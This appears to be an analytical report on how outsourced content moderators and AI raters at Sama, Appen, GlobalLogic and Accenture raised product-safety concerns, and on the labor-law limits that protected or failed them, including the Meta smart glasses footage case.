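Failures of moderation in Africa mainly harmed Facebook's users. During the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, a viral post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and linked him to the region's ruling party. Commenters called for action against him. On November 3, 2021, three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. In December 2022, his son Abrham sued Meta in Kenya together with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International adviser whom similar posts had falsely accused, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group.

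Among other things, they want Facebook to employ enough moderators with the necessary languages and local knowledge. Moderators in Nairobi had relevant evidence. An Ethiopian moderator told Hellerstein that he had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each post, and that in January 2022 he watched a massacre in which he recognized people he had grown up with. According to court records Odongo describes, Sama later cut the limit from 70 seconds to 50, which raised the risk of errors. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the job losses of January 2023 particularly affected moderators who handled languages such as Hausa and Zulu. Nation's article on the new union connected poor moderation with the violence in Tigray, and cited a Wall Street Journal finding that Facebook devoted 87 percent of its resources for fighting misinformation to the United States and Western Europe.

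More moderators might not have been enough, however. Meta also had a "trusted partner" program through which local organizations could report dangerous posts directly to the company. Gathimba (2026) reports in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Ethiopian members of the program said Facebook was complacent about their reports. One was told that Facebook's staff were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba adds that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing posts because removal could hurt its user engagement figures. These are the critics' accounts, and Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and in partners with local knowledge. But if the accounts are accurate, people who knew the language and had a direct line to the company still failed to get posts removed, and a moderators' union with the same access could have met the same response.

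The Ethiopian case also shows that a product-safety complaint can reach a Kenyan court without a union. The petitioners did not need to be employees or represent any, because they went to the High Court, which hears claims about violations of constitutional rights. The moderators' cases are in the employment court because they concern how the companies treated workers. A data workers' body that is worried about a product may therefore find it more practical to give evidence to a rights group than to register as a union and bargain, provided its members can give that evidence without breaching their agreements.

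Meta challenged the court's jurisdiction in this case too, and lost in April 2025. The High Court reasoned that Facebook was operating a content review center in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case. Sama stopped the work three months later. Because the ruling relied on where the moderators worked, a company that moves such work to another country may also make itself harder to sue in the one it leaves. The parties were due back in court in November 2026 to argue over whether the petitioners could add new evidence.

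## Who must listen: Google's raters and the Alphabet Workers Union

In the United States, a union that wins a workplace vote can make the employer bargain. The Kenyan moderators' union apparently never gained this power. But only an employer has to bargain, and Google says it does not employ the people who rate Gemini's answers. Since 2022, the Alphabet Workers Union has tried, with mixed results, to prove that Google is an employer of several groups of contract workers.

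The Alphabet Workers Union began in early 2021 for staff of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a national union, and admits full-time employees, temporary staff and vendors' workers in the United States and Canada. Contract staff have outnumbered Alphabet's own employees since 2018. The union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) gives the union's membership as over 1,400. One of the union's stated aims is for Alphabet to act ethically, which gives it more scope to address product safety than purely economic aims would.

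The union has no right to bargain for most of these members, so it relies on publicity, petitions and charges. A charge is a formal accusation to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the main labor law for private employers. A union can file one without bargaining rights. In July 2023, the Alphabet Workers Union (2023) announced a settlement for Tuesday Carne, who had lost her job at a Google data center after asking about holiday pay in a meeting. She received back pay, but the union had filed her charge 19 months earlier.

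Organizing without recognition has also raised wages. It won raters the first raise ever at RaterLabs, an Appen subsidiary whose only known client was Google. The raise was announced in December 2022. *In Response to Worker Demands*, by CODE-CWA, the CWA's campaign to organize technology workers, gives the union's estimate that 3,000 to 5,000 people worked at RaterLabs. Appen had no legal duty to negotiate the raise, and the raters got no contract to enforce. Petitions don't oblige a company to negotiate either. In July 2026, union leaders delivered one with 4,500 signatures to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking for protection from layoffs. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) describes the delivery.

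### A rater writes to Congress

Ed Stackhouse had been a Google rater for about ten years, most recently through Appen, when Google began having raters evaluate answers from its chatbot Bard. In May 2023, with help from other union members, he sent a letter to a Senate hearing on AI. He warned that the speed at which raters had to work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product (Alba, 2023, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*).

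In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*, Stackhouse (2023) later described how this happened. Raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. If they were too slow, an automated system could lock their accounts, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. They could give up a task for lack of time, but doing so too often could also lock their accounts. Most therefore rated as accurately as they could in the time they had.

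Google disputed that AI automatically flagged raters for exceeding time targets, and said that Appen handled performance reviews. But the documents Alba obtained support the complaint about time, since some deadlines were as short as three minutes. They also show that the guidelines tolerated some inaccuracy. One example answer gave the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film, and the guidelines classed this as minor because the question was only who Jackson was. That standard is reasonable for grading helpfulness, but a rater applying it to a medical question needs time to check whether a mistake is minor.

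It is harder to establish whether rushed ratings made Bard dangerous. Google said it had many other ways to improve accuracy, and that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been grading tone or presentation instead. Stackhouse could see the time limit and the answers, but not what Google did with the ratings.

Raters had few other ways to raise such a warning. They told Alba that they could communicate with Google only through a comments field on each task. That works for reporting one bad answer, such as a list of words that repeated "WOKE" 42 times, but it is poorly suited to reporting that a time limit is causing mistakes across thousands of tasks. Raters also had no one to ask when they wondered why one answer contained a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google said that it did not train Bard on data from ChatGPT.

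On May 31, 2023, Stackhouse and five other raters learned that they had lost their jobs "due to business conditions". Minutes earlier, they had received an unsigned non-disclosure agreement. They had also just received several emails offering bonuses for longer hours, so a shortage of work is an unlikely explanation. The union filed charges on June 14, naming Google and Appen as joint employers. It alleged retaliation, and also that the workers had been forbidden to discuss their dismissals publicly and told that wages might fall if they unionized. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) added that NDAs discouraged raters from talking even to Google workers on other teams.

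Nine days later, Appen told the six that it would reinstate them with back pay, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). One of them, Michelle Curtis, said she would not have got her job back if she had acted alone. She may well be right, since the union filed the charge and publicized the dismissals. But because Appen reversed the dismissals so quickly, the labor board never ruled on whether they were illegal or whether Google was responsible. Google called the dispute a matter between the workers and Appen, and Appen did not answer Alba's questions.

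Some lawmakers took up the same argument. On September 13, 2023, Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led colleagues in a letter to Google and eight other AI companies (Office of Rep. Jayapal, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*, 2023). The letter warned that poor working conditions could make AI systems worse, since workers screening for dangerous answers may have little time to assess them (Office of Sen. Markey, 2023). Stackhouse was in Washington that day to make the same case. His letter may have influenced theirs, but the lawmakers also drew on academic research and reports from other countries. The lawmakers could publicize the problem and question the companies, but their letter did not oblige any company to give raters more time.

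Stackhouse's letter is nonetheless one of the clearest cases of a data worker taking a product-safety concern to public officials with a union's help. He used his own name rather than having the union pass on his concern confidentially, and he lost his job and got it back. The other raters who spoke to Alba withheld their names for fear of being fired. Stackhouse's reinstatement did not last long in practice, because Google ended all its contracts with Appen in March 2024. The union estimated that this affected at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada.

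### Pay talk at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic began hiring "super raters" for Google's AI products in 2023, mostly people with advanced degrees or experience in fields such as teaching and writing. Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher, started on May 1 as one of the first 25. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and the team eventually reached about 2,000.

Super raters whom GlobalLogic hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those from staffing agencies earned $18 to $22 for the same work. These figures are from *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which summarizes reporting by WIRED. The pay gap gave the raters a grievance to organize around, but they had different employers.

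The raters worked remotely and got to know one another in online social channels that GlobalLogic had encouraged them to use. On January 21, 2025, Levario and other union members posted a survey there about pay and working conditions, addressed to all of their roughly 1,800 coworkers. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned using the channels during working hours. At a meeting, a manager told staff they could still talk about films, books, food and pets. In a recording the union shared with the press, the manager said pay and days off were matters for one-on-one conversations.

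The day after the meeting, Levario sent a whistleblower complaint to GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, but GlobalLogic's own head of human resources answered it. Fraizer reported that the reply came at 8:59 the following Monday morning and that GlobalLogic had fired Levario by 1 p.m. The timing does not prove that the complaint caused the dismissal, and Levario said GlobalLogic's stated reason was a breach of the new policy on social channels, but complaining to the parent company did not protect his job.

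Union membership tripled afterward but was still only about 60 by February 2025, though reports differ on the dates. That is roughly 3 percent of the 1,800 workers, and the labor board normally requires signatures from 30 percent before it holds an election. A group this small can run a survey and attract reporters, but it cannot easily claim to speak for the whole workforce.

GlobalLogic dismissed two more organizers that spring. Michael Bailey, a super rater, had said that a heavier workload would be easier if his laid-off colleagues were still there. Managers told him at a disciplinary meeting that his attempts to "rally the troops" were having a negative effect. He recorded the meeting with their consent and posted it in a private chat for union members, where a manager found it. The other organizer had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join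 the union. The American law that protects union activity does not cover supervisors.

GlobalLogic also stopped content moderators from asking each other too many questions, but kept its strict accuracy target. Moderators who can't ask a colleague about a difficult case are more likely to get it wrong, so a rule that may have been meant to hinder organizing could also have made the product less safe.

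GlobalLogic workers published their demand letter in April. That August, more than 200 people lost their jobs. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and heard only that the project was ramping down. Some workers believed GlobalLogic was punishing them for raising concerns. Others feared they had trained an AI system to replace them, and internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was building an AI system to rate answers. Neither explanation is proven, and both could be partly true. Layoffs on this scale were not new, since hundreds of raters had already lost their jobs in the first months of the year.

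Google again replied that it was not the workers' employer, and said it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer and had not commented on the August layoffs when Goreja wrote about them.

The union filed a charge over Levario's dismissal on February 18, 2025 (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Bailey filed one too. Neither case has a public outcome, and for much of 2025 the labor board lacked the quorum it needs to issue rulings. If the workers win, the board can order GlobalLogic to reinstate them with back pay and change its policies, but it cannot impose punitive damages. A vendor worried about losing Google's business may accept that risk.

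### What the raters asked for

Most of the demands at both vendors concerned working conditions. The GlobalLogic letter asked for job security and fairer pay between groups of raters. The Appen raters wanted the minimum standards that Google had announced for contractors in 2019, including $15 an hour and health care. Stackhouse said that Google excluded raters like him from those standards.

The Appen raters also linked their working conditions to the quality of Bard, so their complaint about time limits concerned both labor and product safety. The Alphabet Workers Union later described Stackhouse's letter as a warning that poor working conditions lead to "unchecked disinformation". Stackhouse came closest to a purely product-safety demand when he asked Google to discuss the quality of its AI product with raters and asked regulators to speak with raters directly. But he did not propose a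 procedure for reporting dangerous answers.

Raters at GlobalLogic had product-safety concerns too. One told the Guardian that managers pressed her to work faster while she handled answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes her account of imagining someone sitting in a car after the diagnosis, searching for the text she was editing. A public letter about pay was perhaps easier for 1,800 people with different specialties to support, because every agency rater could see the pay gap but only those with medical tasks could see a mistake about chemotherapy.

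A vendor can settle some concerns without involving Google. In 2023, Accenture, another of Google's vendors, briefly assigned workers on the Bard project to review obscene and graphic prompts. After one of them complained to Accenture's human resources, the project ended abruptly for the American team, according to Alba. Some of their counterparts in Manila continued to work on Bard. The complaint may have spared the American workers the material, but Google's engineers would not have learned from it whether Bard handled such prompts safely.

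### When a client is also an employer

Under a 2020 federal rule, a client is a joint employer if it shares or helps determine the workers' wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision or direction. It must exercise "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one of these essential terms of employment. A client that only buys the work and rejects what is badly done doesn't qualify. A broader rule adopted under President Biden would have counted indirect control, but the National Labor Relations Board has since restored the 2020 standard, according to LRI Online's *A Joint Employer Fight Will Head From The NLRB To Court* (2026). The decisions against Google rest on direct control, so they don't depend on the broader rule.

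The Alphabet Workers Union first tested the question with a team in Austin, Texas, that checked data for YouTube Music. Cognizant, another large outsourcing firm, formally employed the workers. In October 2022, a majority of the 58 workers petitioned for a union election. Less than three weeks later, Cognizant announced that the workers would have to return to the office, according to a letter to Pichai from Sen. Sanders and other lawmakers (Office of Sen. Sanders, 2023).

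In March 2023, a regional official of the US labor board found that Google and Cognizant were joint employers of a group of YouTube workers. The workers voted 41 to 0 for the union the following month. In July, the board let the finding stand because Google had direct control over the workers' supervision, benefits and hours. Google still refused to bargain, and in January 2024 the board ordered both companies to do so. Insurance Journal's *Google Must Bargain With YouTube Worker Union, US Labor Board Rules* quotes Google as saying it had no objection to the union, provided that Cognizant alone did the bargaining.

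Google's refusal was partly a legal necessity, because an employer cannot appeal a union's election victory directly to a court. It has to refuse to bargain, wait for the board to find the refusal illegal, and then challenge that decision in court. This process lets an employer raise a real legal objection, but it also leaves workers waiting years for negotiations, whether or not the objection is valid.

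The YouTube Music workers never got those negotiations. Google's contract with Cognizant expired in February 2024, a month after the board's order. Members of the team were testifying before the Austin City Council when they learned that they had lost their jobs, according to Democrats on the House Education and the Workforce Committee. Cognizant now does the work overseas under a different contract.

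In April 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because courts decide only live disputes. The contract had ended, so Google and Cognizant no longer had a relationship that could make them joint employers of the team. Judge Henderson (2025), in *Alphabet Workers Union-Communication Workers of America v. National Labor Relations Board*, called the timing "troubling" because the companies had renewed the contract every year until the union's case began to succeed. But she held that letting a contract run out differs from ending it to escape a lawsuit. She also noted that Google and Cognizant had argued against dismissing the case.

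The court also canceled the board's finding that Google was a joint employer, which the union had hoped to use in other pending cases against the two companies. The board could still make the same finding in those cases. Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025) says the case shows tactics that companies can use to escape their duties to contract workers. The court found no such motive, but its decision meant that Google was no longer bound by the order.

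### The Accenture contract and the order of April 2026

The second case concerns Accenture workers who write and design content for Google, including its help pages. Fortune (2023) reported that their jobs had also included improving answers from Google's search engine and chatbot. Some of them therefore did much the same work as raters. They announced in June 2023 that they wanted a union. In July, more than 80 of the 119 workers learned that they would lose their jobs. The union called the layoffs retaliation and filed a charge. Those still eligible voted 26 to 2 for the union that autumn.

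Unlike the YouTube Music team, the Accenture workers got a contract. They reached a first agreement with Accenture in December 2024, without Google, and were negotiating a second by April 2026, according to NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. Contract workers can therefore reach an agreement with a vendor even when the client doesn't take part. The vendor can agree to matters it controls, but the workers wanted Google to take part because, the Alphabet Workers Union (2026) argued, Google still had full control over the work itself.

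On April 8, 2026, the labor board ruled that Google had broken the law by refusing to bargain. Murphy, Prouty and Mayer (2026), in *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC*, ordered Google to negotiate on request over terms and conditions of employment, put any agreement in writing, and post a notice of the violation for 60 days. They awarded the workers no compensation for the time lost, though board member Prouty would have made Google pay for any economic harm the workers could prove. Without such a payment, a company loses little by refusing to bargain while its appeals last.

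Google argued that it had stopped setting wage and benefit standards for Accenture's staff in July 2024, and that this removed a critical reason for calling it a joint employer. The board declined to consider the argument because Google had not raised it in time. The union accused Google of reorganizing its operations to evade responsibility. Google may have had other reasons for the change, but the law gives it an incentive to set fewer standards, because a client that sets a minimum wage for its vendors' workers creates evidence that it is their employer. That incentive runs against what the Appen raters had wanted, which was for Google to apply its minimum wage to them.

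The same incentive could discourage a client from protecting people who report dangerous answers. If Google promised that no rater at any vendor would lose work over such a report, it would be limiting how vendors discipline their staff, and discipline is one of the essential terms in the 2020 rule. That promise alone might well fall short of "substantial" control, but a cautious lawyer could still advise Google not to make it.

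Google said it would appeal because it does not control the Accenture workers' terms of employment, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. Google and the union filed rival petitions in different appeals courts, and on April 23 a random draw sent both to the Ninth Circuit (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *Consolidation Order*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026) called this a blow to Google because the court has largely sided with the labor board. No ruling had become public by early December 2026.

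### What the order would mean for GlobalLogic's raters

The order covers only Accenture's staff in one Google department, in jobs such as technical writer and visual design analyst. It gives GlobalLogic's raters no right to bargain with anyone. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the order, the raters would have a useful precedent, but they would still need to win an election and prove that Google controls their own working conditions.

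They would have some evidence of joint employment, since Google's December 2024 rule on skipping prompts seems to direct their work. But GlobalLogic's managers wrote the policy on social channels, held the disciplinary meetings and dismissed the organizers. Google would argue that it gives its vendor specifications, as any customer might, and that the vendor manages its own workers. The Appen raters' account would help Google, since they said all communication about their AI work came through their employer. A client can weaken the case for joint employment by avoiding direct contact with the raters, but this also makes it harder for them to report a fault.

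If the raters won anyway, Google would have to negotiate over time limits, training and perhaps the right to skip a prompt, which GlobalLogic might not be able to change by itself. The union could also propose that raters who report a dangerous answer receive a reply and protection from discipline. Google would have to bargain in good faith over the parts of that proposal that concern employment, but could refuse to agree to any of them. It would have no duty to bargain over whether to release a model or how to correct its medical advice.

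Such a victory would also cover only some of the workers. Shannon Wait, an organizer for the union, estimates in Fraizer that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Workers at each contractor would probably have to organize and bargain separately, although a rule that makes answers unsafe could apply to all of them. And if Google let its contract with GlobalLogic expire, as it did with the YouTube Music team, its duty to bargain with the raters would probably end.

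## Losing the contract after workers speak: the Meta smart glasses case

When Google's contract with Cognizant expired, the YouTube Music team in Austin lost both their jobs and their claim to bargain with Google. A client can cause the same losses by ending its contract with a vendor whose workers have criticized the client's product. In spring 2026, Meta ended a large contract with Sama in Nairobi, less than two months after Sama's labelers had told two Swedish newspapers about the private footage they saw from Meta's smart glasses. Sama then gave notice to 1,108 people, most of whom had not spoken to the newspapers. Meta says that Sama fell short of its standards, while a leader of an African workers' movement says that Meta was retaliating.

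### Private footage in the labeling queue

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. To train its AI, Meta sent some recordings to Sama, where labelers outlined and named the objects in them. Svenska Dagbladet's *Meta’s AI smart glasses and data privacy concerns* describes the labelers drawing boxes around flower pots and traffic signs. Fortune (2026) reported that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training.

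Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published their investigation on February 27, after speaking to more than 30 Sama employees, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. The workers described footage from the glasses that showed people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026) describes a clip in which the wearer left the glasses on a bedside table and his wife came in and undressed. One worker said of the people filmed, "I don't think they know, because if they knew, they wouldn't be recording."

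Some workers found this distressing to watch, but their disclosure mainly raised a product-safety concern about the privacy of wearers and the people around them. Labelers were well placed to raise it because they see the footage after Meta has, by its own account, filtered it to help remove identifying information, so they can tell when the filter has failed. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that some labelers saw identifiable faces. Labelers could not tell how often the filter failed overall, because they saw only the recordings that Meta sent them.

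### Complaint channels that stopped at the vendor

According to Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that scores companies on labor standards, Sama had a grievance procedure, a whistleblowing channel and a written policy on freedom of association. Staff could also raise problems at meetings, called barazas in Kenya, but managers ran them, and Sama had not recognized any independent workers' body. Fairwork gave the company 3 points out of 10 overall and none for representation.

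Some of the 32 workers Fairwork interviewed feared that they would lose their next contract if they complained. Workers between fixed-term contracts waited "on the bench" without pay. One worker said that free speech existed "on paper but not in practice". Sama did not let Fairwork visit its sites or survey all its staff, so Fairwork had to recruit interviewees through unions, workers' groups and social media, which may overrepresent unhappy workers. Sama promised to keep grievances out of decisions about contract renewal, but Fairwork could not yet judge whether the promise was working.

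Complaining to Sama would have done little good, even for a worker who did not fear losing a contract. Sama could offer a distressed labeler counseling, but only Meta could change the glasses, explain to wearers who might watch their recordings, or stop sending intimate clips to Nairobi. The Next Web reports that the labelers had no way to flag footage they thought someone had recorded without consent, and they could not refuse it without risking their jobs. Sama's managers presumably already knew what the project involved, so a complaint would have told them little.

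It isn't clear whether anyone tried the internal channels first. A newspaper could inform wearers and regulators directly without naming its sources, but talking to one was still a serious risk under Sama's confidentiality agreements.

### What wearers found out

In early March, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, called the newspapers' report "concerning" and asked Meta how it handled the recordings. Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, advised people to think twice before buying or using the glasses.

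That month, American consumers sued Meta in a federal court in California. They alleged that Meta had marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could view them. On August 31, they extended the case to people who had never worn the glasses but had been recorded by them. Meta disputes the allegations. It told Hong that, like many other companies, it may review Meta AI users' data to improve its products.

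Meta's privacy policies had already mentioned human review, but a wearer could easily read that without imagining a stranger in Nairobi watching their bedroom. A wearer who now understands this can decline to share recordings for AI training. But The Decoder points out that the assistant processes speech, images and sometimes video automatically, that users cannot turn this processing off, and that Meta can share the data with third parties. Bystanders have no setting to change. The light on the frame shows them that the camera is on, but not that someone may later watch the recording.

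By making human review widely known, the labelers probably achieved more than an internal complaint would have. But in September, Meta was still defending the practice and had not given it up.

### The layoffs and the liquidation

A former Sama worker, called Grace in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), said that Meta had cleared all the work queues by around midnight on the day the newspapers published their story. Grace said that a search for the newspapers' sources followed, with the warning "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". Neither Meta nor Sama responded to Arends.

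On April 16, 48 days after the story, Sama issued the redundancy notices. It had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The layoffs covered roughly a third of Sama's Kenyan workforce, which Fairwork had put at more than 3,000. The Next Web reported that workers got six days' notice, while *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (Kamau, 2026) said the jobs would last until the end of April.

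Kenyan law requires severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service, plus notice or pay instead of notice, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub*. Grace earned 30,000 shillings a month, or about $230. After five years at that salary, a worker would be due at least 75,000 shillings in severance, or two and a half months' pay. Workers Sama employed on a series of short contracts might have trouble getting all their years counted.

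A job at Sama was also hard to replace. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for the company's training. Those who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama later earned 37 percent more per month than the comparison group. Those who got only the training had gained nothing after two and a half years. This suggests the benefit came mainly from the job, not from skills workers could sell elsewhere. People who left Sama during the study still reported higher earnings, but they left one at a time and did not have to compete with a thousand former colleagues for similar work.

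When Sama dropped its work for OpenAI in early 2022, it moved most of the roughly three dozen workers to other projects, though at lower pay. It could hardly do the same for more than a thousand people after losing the client that supported much of its Nairobi operation.

In April, Sama spoke of "ensuring continuity across our broader operations". Less than seven months later, TIME's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported, based on a letter to creditors, that Sama was winding down and selling off its assets. The lawsuits were certainly a burden, since former moderators alone were seeking $1.6 billion (Associated Press, 2026). But Sama had been in court since 2022 and had kept operating while it had Meta's contract, so losing it may have mattered at least as much.

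The liquidation also makes it harder for workers to collect any money they win from Sama, so they depend more on their claims against Meta. That November, The Oversight Lab complained that the outsourcing model leaves workers pursuing claims against a contractor, Ngugi reported.

### The dispute over why Meta left

Meta told the BBC that it had ended its partnership with Sama because "they don't meet our standards", according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). Meta did not specify which standards or when it had decided this. Sama said it had received no warning of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers who had spoken out and that the standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to the allegation.

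Meta's and Wambalo's explanations could both be true. If Meta's standards require vendors to keep their work confidential, the leak itself violated them. But Meta might also have ended the contract because it thought Sama was careless with intimate recordings, or because it thought nobody should be labeling them. Ending the labeling altogether would have been good for wearers but would have eliminated the same jobs. Meta also had legal reasons to leave, since Kenyan courts had repeatedly refused to drop it from the moderators' lawsuits. HapaKenya (2026) interpreted the timing as a sign of mounting legal and regulatory pressure.

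The timing makes coincidence unlikely. Meta had used Sama since 2017. If it had been equally likely to end the relationship at any point in those nine years, the chance of its doing so in the 48 days after the story would have been about one in 70. But Kamau wrote that Meta had "decided not to renew" the contract, so it may have been due to expire that spring anyway. Even if the story did lead Meta to leave, the dates don't show whether Meta wanted to punish the workers, protect its users or get away from a troublesome vendor.

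Grace's account is more specific but leaves the same doubt. She said staff were told that the Swedish story was the reason for the layoffs, but whoever told them may have been guessing, or may have wanted to blame the leakers. Clearing the queues overnight could have been a punishment, but a company would also do this if it had just learned that strangers were watching its customers undress.

Meta's records could probably settle why it dropped Sama. An audit from before February 27 that found serious faults at Sama would support Meta's explanation, especially if Meta had dropped other vendors over similar faults. Internal messages from March might reveal the motive. If the records show that another vendor received the same kind of footage under the same rules, Meta can't have dropped Sama to protect its users' privacy. A court could order Meta to hand over such documents, but the American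 lawsuit is about how Meta marketed the glasses and handled the recordings, so the reason for dropping Sama may never come up.

### A workers' movement and a rights group

Before the story, thirty-five workers affiliated with the Africa Tech Workers Movement had gone to court to challenge a business bill that could limit companies' liability for abuses in outsourced work. Fairwork described the bill as still before Parliament in late 2025, although the president of the Data Labelers Association has said it passed in 2024. Published accounts of the glasses case credit the disclosure to individual workers and the two newspapers, not to the movement or any other collective body.

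After the layoffs, Wambalo publicly accused Meta under his own name, which Sama's workers could not safely do while looking for new jobs. This was useful, but Meta had already made its decision. The movement had no agreement with Meta or Sama that would have let it question the decision beforehand or see the reasons for it.

The Oversight Lab, a rights group rather than a workers' organization, did more to turn the workers' accounts into evidence. It filed a formal complaint asking Kenya's data protection commissioner to answer within 90 days whether the people in the recordings had consented, whether their data had crossed borders and whether the companies had assessed the privacy risks. According to TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta’s smart glasses footage investigated*, the group was in contact with labelers who had handled the footage and were willing to testify anonymously.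 It acted much like a trusted intermediary because it could pass the workers' evidence to an official with legal powers while keeping their names from the companies, though it could not protect their jobs.

### Colleagues who had told nobody anything

The workers quoted in the press were anonymous, but this did not protect their colleagues' jobs. Most of the 1,108 people Sama laid off worked on the program that Meta had ended, and they lost their jobs whether or not they had spoken to anyone. The newspapers had a little over 30 sources, equivalent to about 3 percent of the number laid off.

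This problem is smaller for airline reporting programs, because an airline cannot respond to an anonymous report by replacing all its pilots. A client usually knows which vendor handles a project, even if a report names neither the worker nor the company, and can replace that vendor.

In Freeman and Medoff's account, silent workers share the benefits of a colleague's complaint, but at Sama they shared the losses, which gives people in their position a reason to stop a colleague from complaining. Union leaders would face the same pressure. Suppose they believe that reporting a dangerous product carries a 5 percent chance of losing a contract that employs 1,108 people. The expected loss is about 55 jobs, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. The leaders might reasonably want their members' consent first, but they could not consult a thousand people and keep the report secret.

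Vendors also have reason to keep workers quiet. Sama had already accused Daniel Motaung of endangering its relationship with Facebook, although Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. After Sama lost its Meta contract in 2026, a vendor's managers may search for leakers even if the client has never asked them to. Workers elsewhere may also conclude that Sama lost the contract because workers spoke out, whatever Meta's real reason was, and Meta has given them little information that would change their minds.

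A promise not to discipline the person who reports, like the one Boeing made to its mechanics, would not have prevented these layoffs. The client would also have to promise not to cancel or shrink a vendor's contract because of a report, and an independent party would have to be able to check its reasons for any cut. An organization with members at several vendors could make retaliation harder by combining their reports, since the client would not know which vendor to drop. This would not work if only one vendor handled the project.

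## What the law protects when workers speak together about a product

Labor and whistleblower laws mostly restrain employers, so they can stop a vendor from firing workers who speak up but can rarely stop a client from taking its business elsewhere, as Meta did in Nairobi. In the United States, workers are better protected when they complain together about their own conditions than when they warn together about a product. European whistleblower law protects reports about unsafe products, but usually only if someone has broken the law, and it gives unions a secondary role.

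### "Mutual aid or protection"

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on unions in private companies, gives employees the right to organize and bargain. It also lets them engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. If two raters together ask a manager for more time per task, the vendor may not fire them for asking.

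Workers can lose this protection if their purpose has too little to do with their interests as employees, or if they use improper means to pursue a proper purpose.

In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court took a broad view of the purposes that section 7 protects. A union at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter at the plant. One part urged employees to oppose an anti-union clause in the state constitution, and another criticized the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage. The company refused permission, arguing that section 7 covers only disputes over matters that the employer can control. The Court disagreed, although the company controlled neither issue and already paid more than the proposed minimum.

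A vendor could not lawfully fire raters for protesting together about a deadline, even if the client had set it. The Court also accepted that employees may appeal to legislators, agencies and courts, and may support workers at other companies. GlobalLogic's raters could therefore campaign for better pay at Appen.

But the Court added that the connection to employees' interests can become too "attenuated", and left it to the National Labor Relations Board to decide when that happens. The board took a narrow view in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004). Two employees of a nursing home had called a state hotline because the building was dangerously hot for the residents. The board held that section 7 did not protect the call, because the employees were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions. They would have had a much better case if they had complained that the heat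 made their own work unbearable. A rater who tells a regulator about dangerous medical answers purely out of concern for patients is in a similar position.

### Technicians who criticized the programs

The rule about improper means comes from the *Jefferson Standard* case, named after the company that owned a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina. In July 1949, the station's technicians began picketing because the company would not let an arbitrator fully review dismissals. They kept working at full pay, and the company tolerated the pickets.

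In August, some of them handed out 5,000 leaflets in which they asked whether Charlotte was a "second-class city". They complained that all the station's programs were on film and might be up to five years old, and that the station had not bought the equipment to broadcast local ball games. They signed the leaflets "WBT Technicians" but did not mention the union or the dispute. The company fired ten of them, writing in the dismissal letter that they had stopped telling the public it treated them unfairly and started telling the public its service was inferior.

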